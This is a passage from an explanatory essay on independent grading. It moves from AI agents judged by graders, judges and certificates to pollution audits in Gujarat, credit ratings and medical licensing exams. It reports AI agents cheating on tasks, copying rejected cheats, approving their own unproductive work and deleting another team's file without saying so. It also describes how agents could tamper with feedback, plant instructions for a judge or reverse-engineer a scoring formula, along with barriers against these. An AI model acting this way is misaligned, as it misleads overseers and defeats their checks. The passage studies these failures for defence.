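The study is also a pilot with one agent model and one main task. The three runs with the real count varied widely, ending at 92, 117 and 130 sign-ups, an average of 113. Park and Choi also changed their definition of a mistake. They had planned to count only accepted changes that left sign-ups exactly the same. By that definition no grader made any mistakes, because every bad change that the first two graders accepted did harm. Including harmful changes is clearly more sensible, and they report results under both definitions.

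The third grader also reported how far the count had moved, which might have helped the agent think of better changes. Park and Choi therefore ran three more trials in which the agent learned only whether the grader had accepted each change. These trials ended at an average of 110.0 sign-ups, so most of the benefit seems to have come from keeping bad changes off the site.

In one case the judge was arguably right and the sign-up count misleading. The agent removed the step in which new users verify their email addresses, and sign-ups rose by 7. The judge rejected the change because it would inflate the number of unverified sign-ups, and Park and Choi's method recorded the rejection as an error. A business that wants real customers would probably agree with the judge. If that change is not counted as a real improvement, the judge approved 5 of 7 real improvements and 4 of 11 other changes,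 and the likelihood ratio rises from 1.56 to 1.96. The run that peaked at 104 had also gained 9 sign-ups by dropping a verification step. Outside evidence keeps the agent from inventing the number, but somebody still has to choose a measure that reflects real improvement.

A better measure may be slow or noisy. The site could count only users who are still active after a month, but then evaluating each change would take a month. Real sign-ups also vary by chance, unlike the simulator's. A site with about 100 a week can expect swings of about 10 from week to week, so nobody would notice if a testimonial reduced sign-ups by 6. Keeping every change that was followed by a rise would mean keeping many useless changes and rejecting some good ones. Checking real outcomes therefore requires time and visitors as well as software, and it may not be worthwhile for a quick, one-off job.

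### Cheating and honest mistakes

The agent on the sign-up site could mislead its owner without cheating. Park and Choi describe a similar problem on a real web service, where an agent ran for six weeks and judged its own progress. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated because each had produced some new analysis. Over the same period, visits, sign-ups and payments were flat or zero. This was a single case with no comparison, and it prompted the experiment.

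Research agents can also complete a lot of work without making much progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors graded both results and rejected them. A reader who didn't know the field would have mistaken a list of the completed experiments for progress.

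Cheating is a separate danger, and some models cheat far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

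A rate below 1 per cent is good news for anyone who relies on that model's work, but it may not hold in other settings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round after learning that any work that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. Measured rates can also be too low. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a model to search records for cheating and treats the results as lower bounds, because the model may miss some cases.

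A low cheating rate also doesn't show that honest mistakes are rare. Even an honest agent on the sign-up site would have believed that the testimonial helped.

### Keeping the evidence and the score out of reach

The most direct remedy is a grader that checks the outcome itself, by querying the database or the bank instead of relying on the agent's message. This prevents both false accounts and sincere mistakes about what happened from affecting the grade. Advani's results are weak evidence that independent checking also changes what agents claim. On airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, nearly half of the failures were false successes. On telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked, 3 per cent were. Advani warns that the tasks also differed in other ways, and that only one set of tasks let the customer check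 the result.

Checking real-world results helps only if the agent can't fake the evidence the grader uses. An agent working on a real sign-up site might have a web browser and could use it to create accounts. The sign-up count would then no longer be independent evidence, even if the agent never accessed the database directly. Payments from verified customers would be harder to fake.

The agent also must not have write access to the score, so that it can't tamper directly with the program or the file that holds the result. Park and Choi put the agent and the simulator on separate networks with no route between them. The simulator could read the site's files, but the agent could not reach the count. To test the barrier, they placed a secret string on the simulator's network and confirmed before every run that the agent could not fetch it. They also searched the agent's output for the string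 in every cycle and never found it.

This barrier does not stop an agent from writing instructions to the judge into a file that the judge will read, although Park and Choi saw no sign of this. Over a long run, the agent could also use the reported counts to work out the simulator's formula, then design pages to suit the formula instead of visitors. Reporting only acceptance or rejection reveals much less about the formula, and it had little apparent effect on the results in their extra trials.

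An append-only log, which accepts new lines but no changes to old ones, prevents a different kind of manipulation, the rewriting of past results. If the agent keeps only the latest count in a file, it can replace 104 with 91, and later readers won't know that sign-ups fell. An append-only log would still contain the 104. Park and Choi recommend such logs based on the real web service, but their experiment did not test them. These logs can still have false or missing entries, so someone other than the agent has to write them. The police departments in Campbell's example could have kept such a log and still left out the complaints they hadn't solved.

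Park and Choi also recommend that the grader save each rejection in a file that the agent must read before its next cycle, so the agent can't carry on as if it had succeeded. But Vaid's experiments, with 20,111 agents, suggest being careful about what goes into the file. Most agents that saw a teammate's cheat copied it even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. It would be safer to record the verdict and the reason for it, and to keep the rejected work where other agents can't see it.

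### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

All these barriers work only if the agent can't get around them. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) asked how to train an agent so that it has no incentive to tamper with its feedback, even when it can influence every feedback channel.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action and receives feedback on that same action. Suppose it can either improve a web page, which a supervisor scores at 1, or tamper with the feedback system, which the supervisor scores at 0. Tampering makes the agent's next score appear 10 points higher. Improving the page earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper.

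Decoupled approval separates the action that the agent takes from the action that the supervisor scores. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current habits. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and it learns only from the answer about the second. If *p* is the chance that the action it carries out is tampering, the average feedback is

for improving the page: 1 + 10*p*

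for tampering: 0 + 10*p*

Tampering still corrupts the scores, but it raises both by the same amount. Improving the page scores 1 point higher for any value of *p*, so the agent learns to prefer it.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented its feedback, and it could push the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount:

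| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but one that had learned to avoid detection by moving each block a little at a time. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to 6 per cent, the same level as an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering, which suggests that the remaining cases were accidental. In a second version with a different learning method, decoupled approval cut tampering from 26 to 12 per cent.

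Most of the fall from 78 per cent came before the two actions were separated. Under approval training, the supervisor scores an action on its overall merits, and the agent picks the action that will get the most approval at that moment. This gives it no incentive to create chances to tamper later, although it still took those it came across. Drawing a separate action removed most of the remaining incentive to tamper.

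The method's guarantee holds only if tampering shifts every score equally. Suppose tampering added 10 points only to the supervisor's scores for tampering itself. Tampering would then average 10*p* points, while improving the page would always earn 1, so tampering would score higher on average whenever *p* exceeded 0.1. Persuading the supervisor to approve of tampering would have much the same effect.

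The supervisor must also be able to judge which actions are good before seeing their results. This was not a problem in the apple experiment, because the approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards. The sign-up site had no such supervisor. The stronger model would have made the same mistakes if it had scored each change in advance, because it couldn't predict how visitors would respond.

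## When the producer's own evidence is enough

Some work comes with a certificate, which is evidence from the producer that anyone can check without trusting the producer. A school needs an outside examiner to confirm that an AI tutor has taught a class fractions, but anyone can do the division to check the tutor's claim that 83 divides 8,051 exactly. A blanket rule against AI systems vouching for their own results would exclude certificates as evidence.

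A certificate can take the place of an outside grader if it meets four conditions:

- Checking it costs far less than doing the work again.
- Anyone can check it, including people who would like to find a mistake.
- The verdict doesn't depend on who did the work or how.
- It covers the whole of the claim that the reader relies on.

The producer then supplies the evidence but has no control over the verdict. A false claim has almost no chance of passing, so by Bayes' rule a pass is very strong evidence that the claim is true.

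### Multiplying two numbers

Suppose somebody wants to split 8,051 into smaller factors. If they try the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), they first succeed on the 23rd attempt. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

The RSA numbers are much larger versions of this puzzle. RSA Laboratories began publishing them in 1991 to encourage research on factoring, the problem on which RSA encryption depends. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to factor one that is 896 bits long. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the 270-digit number and its two 135-digit factors. Finding the factors took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 graphics chips running the whole time, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). A computer can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second.

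Readers can make a partial check by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. The first digits also agree, since 6.366 × 6.472 is about 41.20 and RSA-896 begins with 4120. Only the full multiplication is conclusive. RSA Laboratories made each number from exactly two primes, so any two factors larger than 1 must be the right ones.

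The multiplication does not show how anyone found the factors. RSA-260, a slightly smaller number, had been factored 16 days earlier, and Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, asked whether the researcher had really used only "good old pencil and paper". The factors were correct either way. Weis's factors also don't prove that Claude helped to find them. A company considering the same agent for another job would need separate evidence of what it had done.

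### Seventeen million lines of proof

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Its inputs are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at every negative even number, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong.

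On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a correct proof found with Claude. It consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading the code at one line per second, without a break, would take 197 days.

Nobody has to read a Lean proof to know whether it is valid, because a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel has no information about the author, so it would give the same result for the same proof from Claude, a professor or a student. Confident wording doesn't affect the result.

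The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checking programs had accepted the result. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files and that a second, independently written kernel found no errors. He also checked a version of about 76,000 lines that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted five days after the original.

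Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the raw proof for others to check, with instructions, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Eryk Schiller, a computer scientist in Geneva, built the whole archive from its source code, as described in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026). The cost of checking varied greatly:

| Check | Computer | Time |
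|---|---|---|
| Compiling all the original files (Schiller) | 20 cores | 52 hours |
| Second kernel, on the raw proof (Sutherland) | 80 threads | 28 minutes |
| Fastest checker, on the raw proof (Sutherland) | 64 threads | Just over 3 minutes |
| Six kernels, on the short version (Rubinstein) | University cluster | 5 hours |

Even the fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, more than most laptops have. But a university can easily afford that much memory, and a different answer from one honest university would have been enough to alert others to a possible error.

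Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the producer's own model helped with the grading. The result depended on the checking programs, and anyone who doubts Claude's report of their output can run them without it. Claude's involvement would be a serious objection if the result had depended on its opinion of the proof.

The checking programs can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but a bug that lets a false proof through would make the certificate unreliable. Using several independently written checkers helps, because a bug in one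 is unlikely to be in the others. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. One of these, written by Breitner, was the fastest in Sutherland's tests.

### What people still had to read

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but a person has to read that statement to check that it means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the roughly twenty lines that matter, which cover Alpöge's main theorem and four related ones.

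Even a short statement can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This looks right but is false, and so impossible to prove, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove would be more dangerous. If a slip required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no numbers would qualify, so the statement would be automatically true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

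Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that the first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean made no exception for 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the Lean version has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. If that value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Two mathematicians noticed the gap, and the present statement excludes 1.

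That statement is in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it well before Alpöge's proof appeared. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Other theorems are much harder to check this way. Xena describes a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of new definitions, and when the post appeared in November, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

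People also had to confirm that the proof used no extra assumptions. Lean lets an author declare an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and for Alpöge's it listed only the three that Mathlib uses throughout.

A certificate that relies on an added axiom can still have value if readers can see the axiom. *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) has Lean proofs of its main theorems, but some of these proofs assume that a computer search returns "true". The paper states this assumption beside each theorem, so a sceptical reader knows which search to rerun.

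Nielsen argued that Alpöge's proof was empty because a geometric condition inside it was defined as "true". Schiller confirmed the observation but rejected the conclusion. A proof that 2 + 3 = 5 remains valid even if it also states that 2 = 2. An empty step adds nothing, so if the kernel accepts the whole proof, the other steps must be enough. Schiller didn't try to explain the mathematics, and a certificate doesn't explain it either, so mathematicians who want to understand why the hypothesis is true still have most of their work to do.

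### Proofs in prose, and code that proves less

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. About 45 per cent came with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three had Lean code.

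The single original error isn't statistical evidence that the papers with code are more reliable, because it had a better than even chance of falling among the papers without code. The reason to trust the code is that Lean's kernel checks each step of a proof. If a sign error breaks a step, the proof won't compile, whereas in prose somebody has to notice the error.

Lean code doesn't always certify a paper's main result, though. Xena counts 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "includes Lean code" could be misled.

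OpenAI's December papers on four-dimensional spheres show how to divide a claim correctly. The smooth Poincaré conjecture held that any smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to it as a smooth space. One exception disproves the conjecture, and OpenAI's Lean proof supplies one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also claim there are infinitely many exceptions. The Lean proof fully certifies that one exception exists, but readers have to examine the written argument to check that there are infinitely many.

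### Software tests and real-world outcomes

Anyone can easily rerun a program's tests, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the program, but passing them usually certifies only part of the claim that the program works. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years. The fake C compiler in *SpecBench* passed its visible tests by using a table of answers, so its passing showed very little beyond the fact that the table contained those answers.

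A formal proof can cover every input, but only for properties someone has written down. If the specification for a payment program omits refunds, a proof that the program meets it does not show whether refunds work correctly. When the written requirements cover the whole job, as in the control task on the sign-up site, checking the work against them is enough.

A file can't contain outcomes such as learning, health and sales for readers to check. An AI tutor can prove that 3/4 + 1/6 = 11/12, but it can't prove that thirty children know how to work it out, so somebody has to ask them. A drug company can let anyone recalculate its results from the trial data, but that doesn't show that the patients took the drug or that the company recorded every side effect. A shop's agent can show that its sales figures add up even if some of the sales never took place. In each case, readers can check the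 calculation, but they need outside evidence of what happened.

### Grading to improve and grading to decide

Teachers distinguish formative grading, which guides work in progress, from summative grading, which other people rely on to make a decision. A producer's checks on its own work are formative, and the work would be worse without them. The case against self-grading applies to summative grading.

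Training can make a model better at judging its own work. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary prose. The company first trained a separate model to find faults in proofs, starting from examples that human experts had scored. It then rewarded the proof-writer both for good proofs and for accurate assessments of them, so admitting a mistake earned a higher reward than hiding it. Without this training, the proof-writer tended to label its proofs correct even when the separate model could easily find the flaws. The trained model's proofs improved when it checked and revised them over several rounds. Using a great deal of computing power, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, though that score doesn't isolate the effect of self-checking.

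In that training, a different model scored the proofs and the self-assessments, so the proof-writer did not decide its own reward. Even a very useful self-check makes a poor final grade. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its self-check catches half of the 40 mistakes and the model corrects them, so 80 answers are now right, a third more than before. If the model runs the same check again, it will pass all 100 answers, including the 20 that are still wrong, because the check can't detect those mistakes.

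Repeated attempts raise the chance that a fallible judge will approve a bad answer. If a judge wrongly approves 1 per cent of bad answers, independently each time, an agent that submits 100 bad answers has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. A sound proof checker, by contrast, rejects every invalid proof, however many an agent submits. An agent can therefore run Lean's kernel thousands of times while it works, and readers can use the same kernel to judge the finished proof.

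## Auditors chosen and paid by those they audit

Someone has to measure a textile mill's smoke at the mill, because the smoke blows away before anyone reads the report. Regulators rarely have enough inspectors, so many rely on private auditors. Using a separate firm may not solve the problem of self-grading, because the mill usually chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor that reports bad news may not get the job next year.

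Company accounts, credit ratings and carbon offsets work in much the same way. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They had run an experiment in Gujarat, India, to see what would change if the audited party didn't hire the auditor.

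### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court made yearly audits compulsory for the plants most likely to pollute. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in waste water and chimney gas, and sends a report to the plant and to the state's Pollution Control Board.

The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed qualified members and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors that filed false reports could lose their certificates.

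The prices suggest that auditors skipped much of the measuring. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, and some reportedly paid as little as 10,000. Taking all the readings at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so an auditor that did the work properly would usually have lost money. The Board considered the reports too unreliable to use. Manufacturers went to court to have the scheme abolished, complaining that the Board had never acted on the reports, according to a teaching case from the Harvard Kennedy School (2016). They lost in 2010, when the court told the Board to use the data.

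### Four changes

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that the researchers judged subject to audit by private firms. Most were textile factories. A lottery placed 233 of them in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
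- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, as measured by the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

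Under the second-year rules, an auditor with ten plants would lose 175,000 rupees by dropping from the top half to the bottom quarter. The colleges did not share the auditors' temptation to please the plants, because they were licensed to audit a different class of plant.

### What the backchecks found

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of the plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent in the colleges' readings.

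This resembles the spike at 65 in New York's exam scores, except that the teachers raised real marks by a few points, while many of the auditors seem to have invented their figures. Auditors also reported readings just under the limit for some very clean plants, perhaps because making up an ordinary number was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

Across all the pollutants, the estimates give roughly these results:

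| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | 5% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The last row is the difference between the first two, so it would be too low if auditors also reported some clean readings as dirty. If they never did, auditors in the old system hid about two-thirds of violations (29 of every 44), so a report of compliance was only 1.5 times as likely for a clean reading as for a dirty one. Such a report was about as informative as the stronger model's approval of changes to the sign-up site. The reform raised the ratio from 1.5 to about 7, and the share of compliance reports that were correct from 66 to 92 per cent.

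### The same firms under different rules

The reformed system might have attracted better auditors without changing how any of them worked. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some audit firms worked in both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. They compared each firm's reports on its reformed plants with its reports on its other plants. Reports from the reformed plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance, slightly more than the 15-point difference across all firms.

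A difference in who was hired can't explain this result. Better pay making firms more honest can't explain it either, because a firm's extra income would have been available for all its audits. A firm may have sent its more careful staff to the reformed plants, but that too would have been a response to the new rules.

The evidence is weaker when the comparison within firms also controls for each plant's true pollution. This comparison can use only the smaller set of backchecked readings, and the estimated improvement (0.15 standard deviations) could be due to chance.

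### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution hardly changed. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

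Both results make sense given how the Board punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore risked the most from an honest report, and they made most of the reductions. As a result, the average is sensitive to a few extreme readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, though the researchers believe those readings were genuine.

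*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by the same researchers for the experiment's funder, describes a companion trial that doubled government inspections from two a year to four. In the early results, the Board issued more citations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. This drop was smaller than the one under the audit reform, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that better audits work better than extra inspections.

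The researchers estimate that independent auditing cost plants, auditors and the regulator a total of about $1,300 more per plant and brought $7,300 per plant in benefits from cleaner air and water. They call these figures far from definitive.

### Which change mattered

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They probably depended on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, one known for leniency would keep winning business despite the backchecks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the readings, and without backchecks an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe.

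The timing gives some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy raised the pollution they reported. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump at the other plants. But the researchers also showed auditors how their first-year readings scored for accuracy, and that feedback may have contributed to the jump.

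A reform in Italy comes closer to testing the choice of auditor alone. Until 2011, mayors could choose who audited their towns' budgets. The government then switched to random assignment, which took effect in each town when the current auditor's term ended (Accounting Today, *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*). *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns before and after they switched and found lasting improvements in budget surpluses and debt repayments. The gains were largest where mayors were most likely to have captured their auditors before the reform. They were also larger where the auditors had more expertise, so switching to an independent but less expert auditor could lose part of the benefit.

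The Gujarat results come from two years in one state, and mostly from one industry. The researchers warn that backcheckers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period. They also suggest that assignments in financial auditing might last longer than a year, because a new auditor needs time to learn a company's business.

### What Gujarat kept

The Board's leaders approved fixed fees, random assignment and backchecks in 2012, but the changes also needed the High Court's approval and took effect only in January 2015. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state and plants have paid a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. The Board was still assigning auditors by lottery in 2020.

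The Board had not introduced the backchecks. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that officials were reading the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the Board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie, which funded the experiment, suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the obstacle. Two other states considered similar schemes but did not adopt them, leaving firms to certify their own compliance.

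Someone reading an audit report can spot a missing page but can't tell a made-up number just under the limit from a real one. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) later compared 26 of Gujarat's audit reports from 2017–2019 with other records. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution, says that air readings in the audits did not match those from the Board's inspections and from automatic monitors. Pollution varies from day to day, so the mismatches don't prove dishonesty, but prompt backchecks could help to explain such differences. The public couldn't look for them because the audit reports were not published.

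In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that require auditors to be assigned at random and bar them from accepting gifts or reviewing their own work. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and an auditor's duties still include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the business being audited. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will also need pooled fees and repeat audits.

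### Credit ratings and company accounts

A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them, an arrangement called the issuer-pays model. Under the less common investor-pays model, prospective buyers pay for the rating.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this conflict of interest affects credit ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, which different methods alone would not explain. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of debts. The agency's surveillance team judged these more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference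 between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required bond issuers to pay upfront. Paying upfront prevents an issuer from withholding the fee because it dislikes the rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

Agencies and auditors also have reputations to protect, which is the main argument for leaving such markets alone. Even in Gujarat, the researchers found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more, which partly supports this argument. They thought that reputation should matter more in markets with only a few large firms, but that recent American experience showed it was not enough without oversight.

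The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added such oversight for auditors of American public companies. It created a non-profit body that decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Under the Act, companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

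One result from Gujarat suggests that checking can help even when plants hire their own auditors. At plants still under the old system, audit firms that had recently had a backcheck reported more accurately. This evidence is tentative, and it may not carry over to company accounts. A college can repeat a chimney reading in an afternoon, but checking how a company has valued its assets requires a new judgement.

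### Four questions about a grader

A grader's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who checks it and what it gains from being accurate. The answers for these systems differ considerably:

| System | Who chooses | Who pays | Who checks | Gain from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Hardly anyone | Little, since leniency won business |
| Gujarat, experiment | A lottery | A central fund | Engineering colleges | Higher pay in the second year |
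| Gujarat, as of 2019 | A lottery | The plant, at a fixed price | Officials, on paper | No bonus among the approved changes |
| Issuer-paid ratings | The issuer | The issuer | Investors, once bonds default | Reputation |
| US company audits since 2002 | The company | The company | An oversight body | Reputation and avoiding fines |

The same questions apply to AI judges and to evaluators that AI companies pay or grant access to. An AI judge earns no fee, but a developer can still try five judges on its agent's work and keep the most generous. That developer has chosen a lenient auditor, as Gujarat's plants did, even if all five judges graded as accurately as they could.

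The school with the AI tutor should therefore choose the examiner itself, or draw one by lot from a qualified list. The tutor's developer could still pay, provided that the fee is fixed in advance and covers a proper exam; a fee too low to cover one is a warning sign.

Checking a random sample is enough if the penalty is large, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model. But the checker must take a new measurement and must not depend on the same clients as the auditor.

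Rewarding accuracy also requires backchecks, because without them nobody knows which graders were accurate. A regulator that only reads the reports can reward those that look plausible, as the invented readings in Gujarat did.

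## Licensing exams run apart from the schools

American medical schools teach and grade their students, but they can't license them, however generously they grade. A future doctor must also pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), three exams called Steps. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), a non-profit body, writes and scores the exams, and each state's medical board decides who may practise there.

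Doctors founded the National Board of Medical Examiners in 1915, when states ran their own exams and a doctor who moved might have to take another one. A national exam solved that problem and let state boards compare graduates of schools they knew little about.

### Questions, pass marks and identity checks

The NBME keeps its questions in a secret bank and gives candidates different sets of them. A computer marks the multiple-choice answers, so a candidate who falls one mark short doesn't get the leniency that New York's teachers showed before the state centralised marking. USMLE (2025) also requires the name on each application to match an unexpired government photo ID exactly, which makes it harder for a candidate to send someone stronger to take the exam.

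Some forms of an exam are harder than others, and test makers correct for this by equating them. Suppose two forms of 200 questions have 40 questions in common. Candidates who take the first form average 150 overall and 30 on the shared questions. Those who take the second average 140 overall and 30 on the shared questions. The two groups did equally well on the shared questions, so the second form is probably about 10 marks harder. A pass mark of 120 on the first form becomes 110 on the second. Real equating uses more elaborate statistics, but the result is similar. According to *USMLE Results and Score*, the share of correct answers needed to pass varies from form to form and is typically about 60 per cent.

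Leaked questions can distort this calculation for every candidate, as coaching on repeated questions does in school tests. If a leak raises the second group's average on the shared part from 30 to 31 out of 40, the group looks more able by about 5 marks out of 200. The second form then looks 15 marks harder instead of 10, and the pass mark falls to 105, even for candidates who never saw a leaked question.

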